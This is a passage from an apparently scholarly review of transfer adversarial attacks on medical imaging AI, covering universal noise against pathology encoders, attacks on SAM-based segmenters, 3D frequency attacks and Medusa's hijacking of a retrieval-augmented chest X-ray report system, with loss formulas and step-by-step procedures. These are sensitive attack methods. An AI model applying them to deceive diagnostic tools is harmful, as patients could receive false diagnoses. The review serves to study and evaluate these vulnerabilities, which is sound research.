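
Under attack, the embeddings form one tight cluster, and the classification head spreads probability across many wrong classes. Smooth muscle was the most resistant to the attack, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its uniform texture.

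As a baseline, the researchers attacked each image with the single-step method FGSM, in a version that needs both the label and the head. It cut UNI2-h's accuracy to 67.2 per cent and Virchow2's to 70.5. UTAP did far more damage, but it used 1,800 updates to FGSM's one, so we can't tell much from the comparison about which part of UTAP's design made it stronger. The FGSM results are more useful as evidence about transfer. The accuracy loss from FGSM was 89 per cent as large on Virchow2 as on UNI2-h, against 84 per cent for UTAP. Since even this simple attack carried over between the two encoders, special regularisation can't be the whole reason for transfer.

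### Noise for one tile, one tissue class or every tile

Wang and colleagues compared UTAP with more specialised noise on UNI2-h. They optimised patch-specific noise for a single tile and class-specific noise for all tiles of one tissue type. Both types maximise the classification loss, so computing either one requires the correct label and the trained head. The researchers also tested a patch-specific version of the Feature Importance-aware attack (FIA), an existing method that targets the features that matter most to a decision.

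| Noise | Accuracy on the tiles used to build it | Accuracy on new tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Patch-specific | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Patch-specific, FIA | 0.8% | 89.5% |
| Class-specific | 1.4% | 29.8% (same class) |
| UTAP | 14.1% | 12.3% |

UTAP works as well on unseen tiles as on those used to create it, whereas noise tailored to one tile does almost no harm on another. Class-specific noise transfers better than tile-specific noise but worse than UTAP, and it has little effect on other tissue types. However, UTAP also uses a different loss, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of making the noise universal. The choice of loss also affects transfer, since a universal pattern built with the classification loss transferred less well to other encoders than one built with the cosine loss.

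These figures measure generalisation across images, and all of them come from the surrogate, so they are not evidence that patch-specific noise fails on other encoders. Wei and colleagues computed each perturbation for a single image, and the perturbations still fooled other models. An attacker who has a particular patient's tiles could compute a new perturbation for each one and would not need noise that works on other patients' tiles. UTAP's practical advantage is that an attacker can prepare it in advance and add it to images without seeing them first.

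### How independent the seven encoders are

The preprint's argument that the encoders "converged on a similar scheme" for representing tissue depends on how independent the encoders are. Mishra and Lotter (2025) report in *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* that Prov-GigaPath was also trained with DINOv2, and that the slides for Prov-GigaPath, UNI2 and Virchow2 came from three different health systems. The review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis* reports that the first Virchow was also trained with DINOv2 and describes Virchow2's dataset as an expansion of Virchow's.

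The remaining three encoders come from the company Bioptimus. According to its *H-optimus-0* page, Bioptimus trained that model on more than 500,000 proprietary slides. It trained the successor, H-optimus-1, on over a million slides. According to *Model card for H0-mini*, Bioptimus and its partner Owkin distilled H0-mini from H-optimus-0, meaning they trained a small network to reproduce a large one's output.

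| Encoder | Pretraining | Slides |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | DINOv2 | over 350,000, Mass General Brigham |
| Prov-GigaPath | DINOv2 | 171,189, Providence |
| Virchow | DINOv2 | about 1.5 million, Memorial Sloan Kettering |
| Virchow2 | DINOv2 | 3.1 million, expanding Virchow's set |
| H-optimus-0 | self-supervised | over 500,000, proprietary |
| H-optimus-1 | self-supervised | over 1 million |
| H0-mini | distilled from H-optimus-0 with a DINOv2 method | 6,093, TCGA |

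These seven vision transformers form four families: UNI2-h, Prov-GigaPath, the two Virchows and the three Bioptimus models. Eight of the 42 transfer pairs lie within a family. When UNI2-h is the surrogate, its six targets belong to the three other families, so the main experiment amounts to about three independent tests of transfer. The two Virchows fell to nearly the same accuracy, 24.5 and 25.5 per cent, as one might expect of such similar models. A mixed pool that contains H-optimus-0 is a weak test of transfer to H0-mini, which was trained to copy it. The TCGA test data are also not entirely new to H0-mini, because its training tiles came from that archive.

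Even so, the pattern does transfer between model families. It cut Virchow2's accuracy by 72 points and Prov-GigaPath's by 48. Shared training data can't easily explain these drops, because UNI2-h, Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath were trained on slides from different hospitals.

### Shared representation or shared architecture

If the pattern transfers because encoders represent tissue in similar ways, it should work best on encoders whose representations most resemble the surrogate's. Mishra and Lotter provide data for a rough check. For each encoder, they computed the distances between the embeddings of 10,000 tiles, then compared these distances between pairs of encoders using rank correlation. A correlation of 1 would mean that two encoders order all the distances identically.

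Agreement was highest between UNI2 and Prov-GigaPath, at 0.555. Virchow2 had lower agreement with UNI2 than with any other pathology encoder in the study. Yet the UNI2-h pattern did much more damage to Virchow2 than to Prov-GigaPath. Two targets are too few to establish a trend, and Prov-GigaPath may simply be harder to fool with any pattern. But this comparison could have supported the convergence explanation and did not.

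The overall resemblance between pathology encoders is also only moderate. *MOSAIC* (Chanda and Madiraju, 2026) compared groups of encoders with several measures, including linear centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when two sets of embeddings have the same geometry apart from rotation and scale. At 20× magnification, which Wang and colleagues used, this alignment averaged 0.50 on one archive and 0.46 on another for the group that takes 224-pixel tiles. A different measure, based on correlated directions, gave about 0.77 on both archives, so how far the encoders have "converged" depends on the measure. All of these comparisons use clean tissue, and encoders that arrange clean tiles differently could still be vulnerable to the same artificial noise.

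Shared architecture is a serious alternative explanation for the transfer. UTAP's masks follow the 14-pixel grid into which the surrogate divides each tile, and the finished pattern visibly repeats that grid. In tests on medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports success rates of 91.1 to 93.4 per cent for every pair of vision transformers. Attacks on each convolutional network succeeded at nearly the same rate whichever surrogate the attacker used, at 72.0 to 73.5 per cent for ResNet50 and 81.2 to 82.4 per cent for Inception-v3. A high transfer rate can therefore reflect a vulnerable target more than a close similarity between the two models.

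In the 2026 article, Wang and colleagues now explain the effect by the patch grid and a shared reliance on cell nuclei, rather than simple convergence. When magnified, the pattern shows dark specks that look like scattered nuclei, which the researchers believe distract any encoder that has learned to attend to nuclei. This is plausible because nuclei matter in most pathology diagnoses, but it is based on how the pattern looks. They did not test it, for example by removing the specks and measuring the remaining damage.

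The three additional models give mixed evidence. KimiaNet and CSCO have no patch grid, yet both lost a lot of accuracy, which counts against a purely architectural explanation. However, Wang and colleagues report their random-noise control only for the foundation models, so part of that loss could come from a general sensitivity to noise. CONCH, a pathology transformer with a different training method, lost only 17 points with a trained head. This is consistent with the DINOv2 recipe playing an important role, but one encoder isn't enough to establish that.

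A DINOv2 encoder trained on ordinary photographs would make a better test. It shares the pathology encoders' architecture and training method, but Mishra and Lotter found that its correlation with five of their six pathology models was below 0.3. If the UNI2-h pattern ruined its performance on tissue tiles, a shared representation of tissue would hardly be needed to explain the transfer. If it didn't, the convergence explanation would gain support. Wang and colleagues did not include such an encoder among their targets.

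### Visibility, alignment and whole slides

The budget of 20/255 is large. It is 7.8 per cent of the full brightness range and five times the 4/255 that Liu and colleagues state for their single-tile attack. Accuracy on every encoder fell further as the budget grew, and the noise became easier to see. Wang and colleagues call the pattern visually imperceptible, but they also describe "clear visual perturbations" on the TCGA tiles. They support the claim that it is imperceptible with example images, but did not test whether pathologists could pick out the attacked tiles.

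Neither version of the study reports a test with shifted, rescaled or JPEG-compressed images. In the experiments, the pattern always lines up exactly with the tile. An attacker who can alter tiles just before they enter the encoder could ensure this alignment. An attacker who alters the slide file earlier does not control where the software will cut it into tiles, and a cut seven pixels off would move the pattern by half a patch. Rescaling and compression would also remove some of the pattern's fine detail. Blurring largely neutralised the original pattern, but a version optimised with the blur included lowered accuracy again. An attacker might prepare for shifts and compression in the same way, though this would perhaps weaken the pattern.

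These gaps matter most for the physical attack that Wang and colleagues propose, in which someone builds the pattern into glass slides or coverslips during manufacture. The scanner would then record it at an unpredictable position and angle, and perhaps slightly out of focus. All the reported experiments are digital.

The preprint contained no slide-level test, but for the 2026 article the researchers attacked SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about whole slides by passing CONCH's tile embeddings to a language model. They computed a new pattern on CONCH itself and added it to the slide's tiles. Accuracy fell from 79.3 to 60.6 per cent in predicting oestrogen receptor status, and from 70.4 to 61.2 per cent for progesterone receptor status. Across all tasks, it fell only from 54.2 to 49.1 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that the damage accumulates across a slide, but this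 average loss of five points is much smaller than most of the losses on single tiles. This was also a shared-encoder attack, because the surrogate was SlideChat's own encoder. No one has yet tested whether a pattern computed on one encoder can mislead a slide-level tool built on another, or Wang and colleagues' suggestion that it could compromise proprietary diagnostic systems.

The 2026 article comes from the same laboratory as the preprint, and no other group appears to have published a replication by early December 2026. Attempting one would require little effort, since the code and most of the encoders are available for research and a pattern takes less than 15 minutes to compute.

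## Transfer attacks on promptable segmentation models

An attacker may not know where the user of a promptable segmentation model will click, but this gives little protection because the Segment Anything Model (SAM) and its medical derivatives encode the image before they use the prompt. An attacker who targets a pathology tool may not know its classification head, which also gives little protection.

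### How SAM turns a click into a mask

SAM's image encoder E, a large vision transformer, turns an image x into an embedding. Its prompt encoder P turns a point or box p into a few vectors. The mask decoder D, a much smaller network, combines the two:

$$y=D\big(E(x),\,P(p)\big).$$

The output y holds one score per pixel, and the pixels with positive scores form the mask. *Evaluation of state-of-the-art deep learning models* explains that SAM's image encoder runs once per image, independently of the prompt. Software can therefore store the embedding and reuse it for every click, which makes SAM fast enough for interactive work.

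The decoder has no other view of the image. If noise δ could make E(x + δ) equal to the embedding of some unrelated picture, every possible prompt would return the mask it gives on that unrelated picture. Real noise gets only part of the way, so the last step of the decoder matters. There, a linear classifier scores each pixel j as

$$y_j=w_p\cdot u_j,$$

where u_j holds the pixel's features, computed from the embedding, and the weights w_p depend on the prompt. A new click thus works much like a new head on a pathology encoder, and a large shift in u_j can defeat many prompts that the attacker never saw, though not necessarily all of them. (The comparison is not exact, since w_p also depends on the embedding.) However, noise in the image cannot change the user's click or box. The decoder still knows roughly where the object is, which a model without prompts would have to work out from the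 damaged image.

### Noise that works on unseen prompts

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack-SAM*, tested transfer between prompts on ordinary photographs soon after Meta released SAM. Their aim was to make a mask disappear. They used ten PGD steps with ε = 8/255 to reduce the loss

$$L=\big\|\max(y,-10)+10\big\|^2 ,$$

which pushes every pixel's score down towards −10, a typical score for background. Pixels already below −10 add nothing to the loss, so the attack concentrates on those that SAM still includes in the mask. This detail mattered. Without the cut-off at −10, PGD left more than three times as much of the original mask.

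To test transfer, the researchers computed noise with one or more source points, then clicked on a different point. They measured the intersection over union between SAM's masks for that point before and after the attack, where 1 means no change.

| Attack | Points used to compute the noise | Overlap with the clean mask |
|---|---|---|
| Known point, one step (FGSM) | 1 | 0.48 |
| Known point, PGD | 1 | 0.05 |
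| Unseen point, PGD | 1 | 0.42 |
| Unseen point, PGD | 100 | 0.12 |
| Unseen point, PGD | 400 | 0.10 |

Noise computed for one point did more harm to an unseen point than a single-step attack did to a known one. Some of this effect may be chance, since two random points can fall on the same object. With a hundred source points, the noise worked on unseen prompts almost as well as on a known prompt, and another 300 points added little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise made for one point mainly affects the area around it, which would explain why spreading the points helps.

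An attacker who uses hundreds of points in effect disturbs the whole embedding, and can do so directly without choosing points. *Segment (Almost) Nothing* (2023) describes prompt-agnostic attacks, including universal noise that lowered SAM's mask quality on new images at 8/255 and, less so, at 4/255. *Robust SAM* (2025) reports attacked images that work with both point and box prompts, so the extra information in a box does not prevent the attack.

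### From public SAM to a private medical model

In all of these tests, the attacker had the target's own weights. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who has only the public SAM. The target's developer has fine-tuned the image encoder on private data and retrained the decoder for a new task, and the attacker knows neither the data nor the task. The medical target was a version of SAM that outlines organs on abdominal CT. Its developers had adapted the smallest SAM encoder, ViT-B, with LoRA.

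Their method, UMI-GRAT, has two parts. The first is a starting noise that the attacker learns in advance, using SAM's largest encoder, ViT-H, and 20,000 ordinary pictures. For each picture, the algorithm makes two new versions of the current noise δ. To get δ₁, it takes five PGD steps that push the picture's embedding away from the clean one. To get δ₂, it looks for the smallest extra change that moves the embedding past a fixed threshold. It then updates the noise:

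$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\eta\cdot\tfrac12\big[(\delta_1-\delta)+(\delta_2-\delta)\big].$$

Xia and colleagues set η to 1, which makes the new noise the average of δ₁ and δ₂. This kind of procedure is called meta-learning because it looks for a good starting point for later optimisation instead of a finished solution. After seven passes through the pictures, the noise should disturb most images, and a few more steps should adapt it to a new image. To attack a CT slice, the attacker first takes one step intended to bring the slice's embedding closer to those of ordinary pictures, then takes ten steps of the main attack.

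The second part deals with a mismatch between gradients. The attacker computes gradients on public SAM, but the best direction for the attack depends on the fine-tuned target. Take an encoder with only two blocks, whose derivatives in public SAM are the matrices J₁ and J₂. If fine-tuning changes them by H₁ and H₂, the chain rule gives the target's derivative as

$$(J_2+H_2)(J_1+H_1)=J_2J_1+J_2H_1+H_2J_1+H_2H_1 .$$

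The attacker can compute only the first term. A real encoder has many more blocks, so the missing terms can add up, and noise that follows J₂J₁ exactly may point in a poor direction for attacking the target.

Since H is unknown, Xia and colleagues add randomness in its place. Let dᵢ be the difference that the noise makes to the output of block i, with d_m the difference at the last block. An ordinary embedding attack maximises the size of d_m. Their gradient robust loss instead maximises

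$$\Big\|\,d_m+\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} r_i\,d_i\Big\| ,$$

where the rᵢ are random numbers from a normal distribution. They present this as a simulation of the uncertainty in the target's gradients. It also has a simpler interpretation. If the rᵢ are independent with mean zero and variance σ², and the size is measured as squared Euclidean length, the average over the random draws is

$$\|d_m\|^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{(m-1)^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\|d_i\|^2 .$$

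The attack therefore aims to disturb every block as well as the final embedding. It may transfer better because it depends less on how later blocks process an early disturbance. The chain-rule argument proves that a mismatch exists. It does not show that normally distributed noise resembles the changes made by fine-tuning, and the evidence for the remedy is experimental.

The researchers compared UMI-GRAT with five existing transfer attacks, all with ε = 10/255 and ten steps. MI-FGSM is essentially PGD with momentum. DMI-FGSM and BSR vary the image randomly while computing gradients, PGN looks for regions where the loss is flat, and ILPD targets features inside the network. The table gives the Dice score on CT as a percentage. A higher error on shadows or a lower score on camouflaged objects means the attack did more damage.

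| Attack computed on public SAM | CT organs (Dice) | Shadows (error rate) | Camouflaged objects (structural similarity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.8 | 4.3 | 0.33 |
| DMI-FGSM | 34.5 | 4.4 | 0.40 |
| PGN | 43.2 | 5.2 | 0.34 |
| BSR | 25.7 | 5.2 | 0.37 |
| ILPD | 33.7 | 4.4 | 0.31 |
| UMI-GRAT | 5.2 | 12.5 | 0.33 |
| UMI-GRAT with ILPD | 3.5 | 15.6 | 0.32 |

A Dice score of 5 means the model's segmentation barely overlapped the organs. Even MI-FGSM halved the score, so a medical developer who starts from SAM is also exposed to simple attacks. UMI-GRAT had a large advantage on CT scans but none on images of camouflaged objects, which are ordinary photographs like the ones SAM was trained on. All the attacks already transferred well to those photographs. The CT result was stable across five runs on a subset of the scans, with a mean score of 2.0 under UMI-GRAT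 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

Nearly all of the gain on CT came from the gradient robust loss. When Xia and colleagues added only this loss to MI-FGSM, the Dice score fell from 40.8 to 6.3. When they added only the learned starting noise, it fell to 37.5. The loss also helped much more than the noise on the shadow model, which used ViT-H. The noise came from ViT-H too, so its possible mismatch with the CT model, which used ViT-B, probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

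These results come from one medical model and one collection of scans. The model should be easy to attack because it was adapted with LoRA, which keeps SAM's original weights. In Pulfer and colleagues' tests on DINOv2, attacks did far more damage to LoRA copies than to fully fine-tuned ones. UMI-GRAT was designed for larger differences between surrogate and target, but Xia and colleagues did not test it on a fully retrained medical encoder.

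Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, included a fully fine-tuned encoder among their targets. For each image, their attack builds a small set of noisy versions, chosen so that any mixture of them should also be damaging, and draws its attacked images from those mixtures. On tasks such as finding shadows, camouflaged objects and roads, they report an improvement of up to 12.7 per cent over earlier attacks. Their main comparison included no medical model.

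Xia and colleagues also tested transfer between the three sizes of SAM, using 500 photographs from its training set. With the smallest model as the surrogate, the largest model's overlap score was 15.4 per cent under UMI-GRAT and 35.0 per cent under MI-FGSM. With the middle-sized model as the surrogate, UMI-GRAT did slightly worse than MI-FGSM on both other sizes, so the choice of surrogate matters even within one model family. The paper gives no scores on unaltered images for this test, so the size of the drop is unknown.

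### Pixel noise and frequency attacks on 3D scans

Transfer is much harder when the surrogate and target share no weights. Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, trained six networks from scratch on each of four datasets of 3D scans. Two were convolutional (UNet and SegResNet), two used transformers (UNETR and SwinUNETR), and two used Mamba, a newer design for long sequences (UMamba-B and UMamba-E). They computed attacks on each network and tested them on the other five. Their main measure, which they call attack success rate, is the average change in Dice score, in percentage points.

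On BTCV, a set of 30 abdominal CT scans, PGD noise crafted on the UNet with ε = 8/255 cut that network's Dice score by 43.66 points. The same noise lowered the other five networks' scores by 1.3 points on average, barely more than the 0.7-point drop that random Gaussian noise caused across all six. All six had learned the same task from the same scans, but this was not enough for the PGD noise to transfer.

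Xia and colleagues' CT test used 2D slices from the same collection, and MI-FGSM noise generated on public SAM lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 41 points. The two experiments also used different ε values and attacks, but shared weights are the most obvious reason for such a large gap.

Malik and colleagues had much more success with a frequency attack called VAFA, which Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation*, had developed for 3D scans. It works like a harmful version of JPEG compression:

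1. Cut the scan into cubes, 32 voxels (3D pixels) wide in Malik and colleagues' tests.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform to each cube. This describes the cube as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness to fine detail, with one coefficient for the strength of each wave.
3. Divide each coefficient c by its own number q, round the result to a whole number and multiply by q again.
4. Turn the coefficients back into voxels, run the surrogate, and raise or lower each q by 1 to make the segmentation worse while keeping the scan looking similar.
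5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, keeping every q between 1 and a limit q_max.

If q = 30, a coefficient of 12 becomes 0.4, which rounds to 0, so that wave disappears. A coefficient of 50 becomes 1.67, which rounds to 2 and becomes 60 when multiplied by 30 again. The attacker learns which information to remove or distort instead of adding noise directly. The method measures damage against the expert's mask, so an attacker without one would have to use the surrogate's prediction on the clean image.

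On BTCV with q_max = 30, VAFA computed on the UNet lowered the other networks' scores by 43.42 points on average. UMamba-E dropped 57.7 points, slightly more than the UNet itself, which dropped 56.2. The next table shows the average drop on the other five networks, with the range across the six surrogates.

| Scans | FGSM | PGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV, abdominal CT | 3.4–6.5 | 1.3–4.4 | 31.6–47.7 |
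| AbdomenCT-1k, abdominal CT | 6.4–9.1 | 2.9–6.1 | 41.9–50.2 |
| ACDC, heart MRI | 3.7–7.8 | 1.6–6.1 | 22.9–27.8 |
| Hecktor, head and neck tumours | 11.6–16.1 | 4.8–15.9 | 6.4–9.9 |

The frequency attack transferred far better than pixel noise on organs, but pixel noise usually did more harm on tumours. The single-step FGSM transferred better than PGD from every surrogate on both sets of abdominal CT scans, and from every surrogate except UMamba-B on the other two collections. Malik and colleagues attribute this to PGD overfitting its surrogate, a problem that Wang and colleagues tried to reduce with random masks in their pathology attack.

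Malik and colleagues repeated the attack with only some frequencies of each perturbation to find out which ones mattered. The low frequencies, which are broad changes in brightness, caused most of VAFA's damage. The researchers suggest that many architectures rely on such general features of an image. This is plausible for organs, which are large and differ in overall brightness. It might also explain the weaker results on tumours, but the researchers did not test either idea.

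VAFA's strength can't be compared directly with a pixel budget, because its limit, q_max, restricts how far each coefficient can move but doesn't cap the change to any voxel. The attack's effect also depends heavily on cube size. With q_max = 20, Hanif and colleagues reduced UNETR's Dice score from 74.3 to 63.5 using cubes 4 voxels wide, and to 28.1 using cubes 96 voxels wide. VAFA usually changed the scans less than pixel attacks did, as measured by LPIPS, which estimates how similar two images look. This is some evidence that VAFA's changes are harder to see, but LPIPS can't establish what a radiologist would notice.

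The BTCV result also depends heavily on q_max. When Malik and colleagues lowered it from 30 to 20, the average loss caused by attacks transferred from the UNet fell from 43 points to 11. The same change made almost no difference on AbdomenCT-1k, where the loss was 49 points at both values. The paper does not explain this discrepancy. One possible explanation is a difference in some other setting, such as cube size.

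It is unclear how much of the damage comes from the attacker's optimisation, because strong compression could harm any segmentation model, even with values of q that were not chosen to cause errors. Testing this would require compressing the scans equally hard with random or uniform values of q, but Malik and colleagues report only Gaussian noise as a control. The choice of surrogate did affect the result, which suggests that optimisation matters, although some surrogates may have led to heavier compression. A later frequency attack by Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2025), in *On Frequency Domain Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation*, reportedly transfers well with minimal loss of information. If so, frequency attacks can transfer without heavy compression.

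### Why SAM-Med3D lost less

Malik and colleagues gave the same attacked scans to SAM-Med3D, the promptable 3D model. They conclude that transferred attacks harmed it less than they harmed the single-dataset networks, and attribute this to its large-scale training. They do not report SAM-Med3D's scores on clean scans, so the actual drops are unknown. PGD noise hardly transferred on three of the four collections, so the scores under PGD can roughly substitute for clean scores there. The table averages SAM-Med3D's Dice scores over the six surrogates and shows how much further VAFA lowered them than PGD did. The last column gives the same difference for the single-dataset networks, averaged over all 30 surrogate-target pairs.

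| Scans | SAM-Med3D, PGD | SAM-Med3D, VAFA | Further loss, SAM-Med3D | Further loss, single-dataset networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV | 72.9 | 66.0 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| AbdomenCT-1k | 76.8 | 70.1 | 6.7 | 40.7 |
| ACDC | 60.5 | 45.1 | 15.4 | 21.8 |
| Hecktor | 36.2 | 37.6 | none | none |

SAM-Med3D's advantage is large on abdominal CT but much smaller on heart MRI, where SegResNet, trained only on ACDC, did at least as well. VAFA attacks computed on the other five networks lowered SegResNet's score by 12.5 points more than PGD did, and the same attacked scans lowered SAM-Med3D's score by 15.2 points more. Large-scale training was therefore not necessary for that level of resistance, and it did not protect SAM-Med3D equally on every kind of scan.

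The Hecktor result provides little evidence about robustness. SAM-Med3D scored only about 36 under PGD, while the networks trained on Hecktor scored 72 to 75 on clean scans. SAM-Med3D probably segmented these tumours poorly even before the attack, so its score had less room to fall.

Prompts could explain much of the difference on abdominal CT. A single-dataset network has to find all 13 organs in BTCV and tell them apart. SAM-Med3D receives a click on the structure it should outline, and the attack can't move that click. If VAFA mainly makes networks confuse one organ with another or miss it entirely, the click supplies the information that the attack removes. Malik and colleagues do not say how many clicks they used or how they placed them. A click at the centre of the expert's mask would help more than one from a hurried user.

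SAM-Med3D also has a different architecture from the surrogates, and its software may prepare scans differently, which could weaken the perturbation. Its training data may have included scans from some of the test collections. Malik and colleagues' comparison changes all of these factors at once, so isolating the effect of large-scale training would require training the same promptable network on one small dataset and on the large one, then testing both with the same clicks.

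They also did not compute an attack on SAM-Med3D itself, so their result covers only transfer from six unrelated networks. An attacker with SAM-Med3D's weights could attack the model directly and would have no reason to use a UNet as the surrogate.

### SAM 2, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D

SAM 2, Meta's successor to SAM, shows that resistance to existing attacks can be misleading. It segments objects in video, and medical developers can apply it to scans by treating the slices as video frames. The user gives a prompt on the first frame, and SAM 2 follows the object using a memory of earlier frames. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried attacks designed for SAM on both models with ε = 10/255. One of them, DarkSAM, lowered SAM's average score on two video datasets by 98 per cent, but SAM 2's by only 22 per cent. Their description doesn't make clear whether they reused noise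 computed on SAM or reran the method on SAM 2.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the stored prompt, the memory, a better architecture and more varied training data all contributed to SAM 2's resistance. They designed an attack for SAM 2 that disturbs the embedding of each frame and makes consecutive frames inconsistent in the memory. It did far more damage than the earlier attacks. SAM-Med3D might be similarly vulnerable to an attack designed for it, but Zhou and colleagues tested video and ordinary images, not medical scans.

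No published transfer attack appears to target MedSAM, SAM-Med2D (another medical version of SAM) or a medical version of SAM 2. Ghosh and colleagues used MedSAM only to decide where to place their noise. The CT model that Xia and colleagues attacked is a poor guide to MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, because their developers changed the encoders much more. According to *LDFSAM*, SAM-Med2D's developers fine-tuned both the encoder and the decoder on millions of medical images and masks. The review *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images* describes MedSAM's encoder as mostly frozen, but Ma and colleagues, who built MedSAM, report retraining it. If their account is right, noise made with public SAM should transfer less well to MedSAM than to a LoRA model, though perhaps still well enough to cause serious errors.

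In the closest available test, Cui and colleagues applied 40 types of image change, meant to imitate real-world conditions rather than optimised as attacks, to MedSAM and SAM-Med2D under five fine-tuning strategies. Models adapted with LoRA lost nearly twice as much performance as fully fine-tuned ones. Pulfer and colleagues found the same ordering under attack, where full fine-tuning moves a model away from the attacker's surrogate. That explanation may not apply to Cui and colleagues' result, because their image changes involve no surrogate. LoRA models may therefore have two separate weaknesses: greater sensitivity to damaged images and a closer resemblance to the public SAM that an attacker can download.

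## Attacks on medical image-text encoders and the retrieval systems built on them

Unlike most attacks on pathology encoders, an attack on an image-text encoder can target a specific wrong diagnosis, because the encoder's labels are text. The attacker can write a false finding, such as "right lower lobe pneumonia", encode it with the same public model, and alter an image so that its embedding moves towards that of the finding.

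### Pulling an image towards a false report

A CLIP-style model labels an image by comparing its embedding with one text embedding per class. Each text embedding acts as the weights w in a linear head, but a hospital can hardly keep it secret because anyone can guess the wording. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026), for example, labelled colon tissue with PLIP by writing each of nine class names into four template sentences and averaging the four embeddings for each class. An attacker who tried a few obvious templates would probably get close to the same nine embeddings.

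Document search relies on the same comparison, so moving an image's embedding can change both the image's label and the documents that a search returns. When Zhang and colleagues used BiomedCLIP to search 725,739 captions, the correct caption came first for 56 per cent of figures and was among the first five for 77 per cent.

In an invented example, all embeddings lie on a circle. Five normal reports are at 0°, 4°, 8°, 12° and 16°, and five pneumonia reports are at 50°, 54°, 58°, 62° and 66°. The class sentences for "normal" and "pneumonia" are at 8° and 58°. The clean image is at 20°, and the attack moves it towards the pneumonia reports.

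| Image embedding | Label | Pneumonia reports among the five nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 20° (clean) | normal | 0 |
| 28° | normal | 1 |
| 35° | pneumonia | 3 |
| 45° | pneumonia | 5 |

The label changes only at 33°, while the retrieved documents change one at a time. A search can therefore return a pneumonia report while the label is still "normal", and a language model given all five documents may use that report.

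Small perturbations can move the embedding of a real image a long way. In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) used PGD to move the embeddings of retinal photographs towards those of photographs with a different diagnosis. On one collection, the altered images had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 to the target image and only 0.34 to the original. When each pixel value could change by at most 0.02 (about 5/255), accuracy fell from 81.3 to about 6 per cent. This was a white-box attack on an image-only encoder. A text target is easier to reach in one respect, because the false report only has to rank above the other reports, even if its similarity to the image is low.

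### White-box attacks on PLIP

Thota and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration of an Adversarial Attack Against a Multimodal Vision Language Model*, attacked PLIP with full access to its weights. They used targeted PGD to make PLIP predict a wrong class of their choice on what appear to be the same 7,180 colorectal tiles that Wang and colleagues used for testing. After ten steps, the success rate was 100 per cent for every tissue type. Most altered tiles had a structural similarity above 0.9 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. The researchers suggest that an insurer could use such an attack to alter diagnostic results and refuse a claim.

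The paper gives neither ε nor the clean accuracy, so its result is a starting point and doesn't measure how fragile PLIP is. It also mentions similar errors in BiomedCLIP but gives no figures. An attacker who has both encoders and the class sentences should almost always succeed, given a large enough perturbation budget. Transfer without a text target is much weaker. For example, the UNI2-h noise pattern lowered CONCH's score by only nine points when CONCH matched tiles to written class names.

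*Light-weight Fine-tuning Method for Defending Adversarial Noise* (2024) describes an early use of a surrogate model in work on medical image-text encoders. The researchers used OpenAI's general-purpose CLIP to compute noise that would pull medical images towards unrelated pictures. They used the altered images as contaminated training data, so their work does not show whether such noise fools a finished medical model.

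### How Medusa hijacks a search

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Medusa*, studied transfer to a medical system that looks up documents before it writes, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. The system works in four steps:

1. A user submits a chest X-ray, and the retriever, an image-text encoder, turns it into an embedding.
2. A search index finds the five stored reports whose embeddings are most similar.
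3. The software combines these reports with the X-ray and a fixed instruction from the provider.
4. A vision-language model, the generator, writes the findings and a conclusion.

The attacker can alter the X-ray but cannot see the retriever's weights or change the instruction. The attacker also does not change the stored documents. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, attackers plant false entries in the document store.

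Medusa's loss turns CLIP's training objective around, so that several false reports attract the image and the true report repels it. Let v be the embedding of the altered image, q₁ to q_K those of the false reports, and r that of the true report. For each surrogate, the attack minimises

$$L=-\log\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(v,q_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(v,q_k)/\tau}+e^{\cos(v,r)/\tau}} ,$$

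where τ, set to 0.07, controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose there is one false report, with a similarity of 0.28 to the image, and the true report has 0.35. The fraction is then 0.27 and the loss 1.31. If the attack swaps the two similarities, the fraction rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

Using several false reports gives the attack a choice of targets. Each report's weight in the gradient is proportional to e^{cos(v,q_k)/τ}, so a report whose cosine similarity is 0.07 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. The attack therefore concentrates on whichever pneumonia report is easiest to reach. A low loss doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed at retrieval, because the loss compares the false reports with only one true report, while the store in the experiment holds a thousand normal reports that compete for the same five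 places in the search results. The attack relies on normal reports being similar enough that moving the image embedding away from one also moves it away from most of the others.

To use this loss, the attacker must supply a true report and so needs some knowledge of the case, unlike in the attacks on pathology encoders that use only embeddings. For a healthy chest X-ray, a generic sentence about clear lungs would probably be enough.

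### Surrogate disagreement and the two loops

Since the target's encoder is unknown, the attack averages L over several surrogates. It also adds a penalty for disagreement between them. If g_j is the gradient of the loss on surrogate j with respect to that surrogate's embedding, and ḡ is the average over n surrogates, the penalty is

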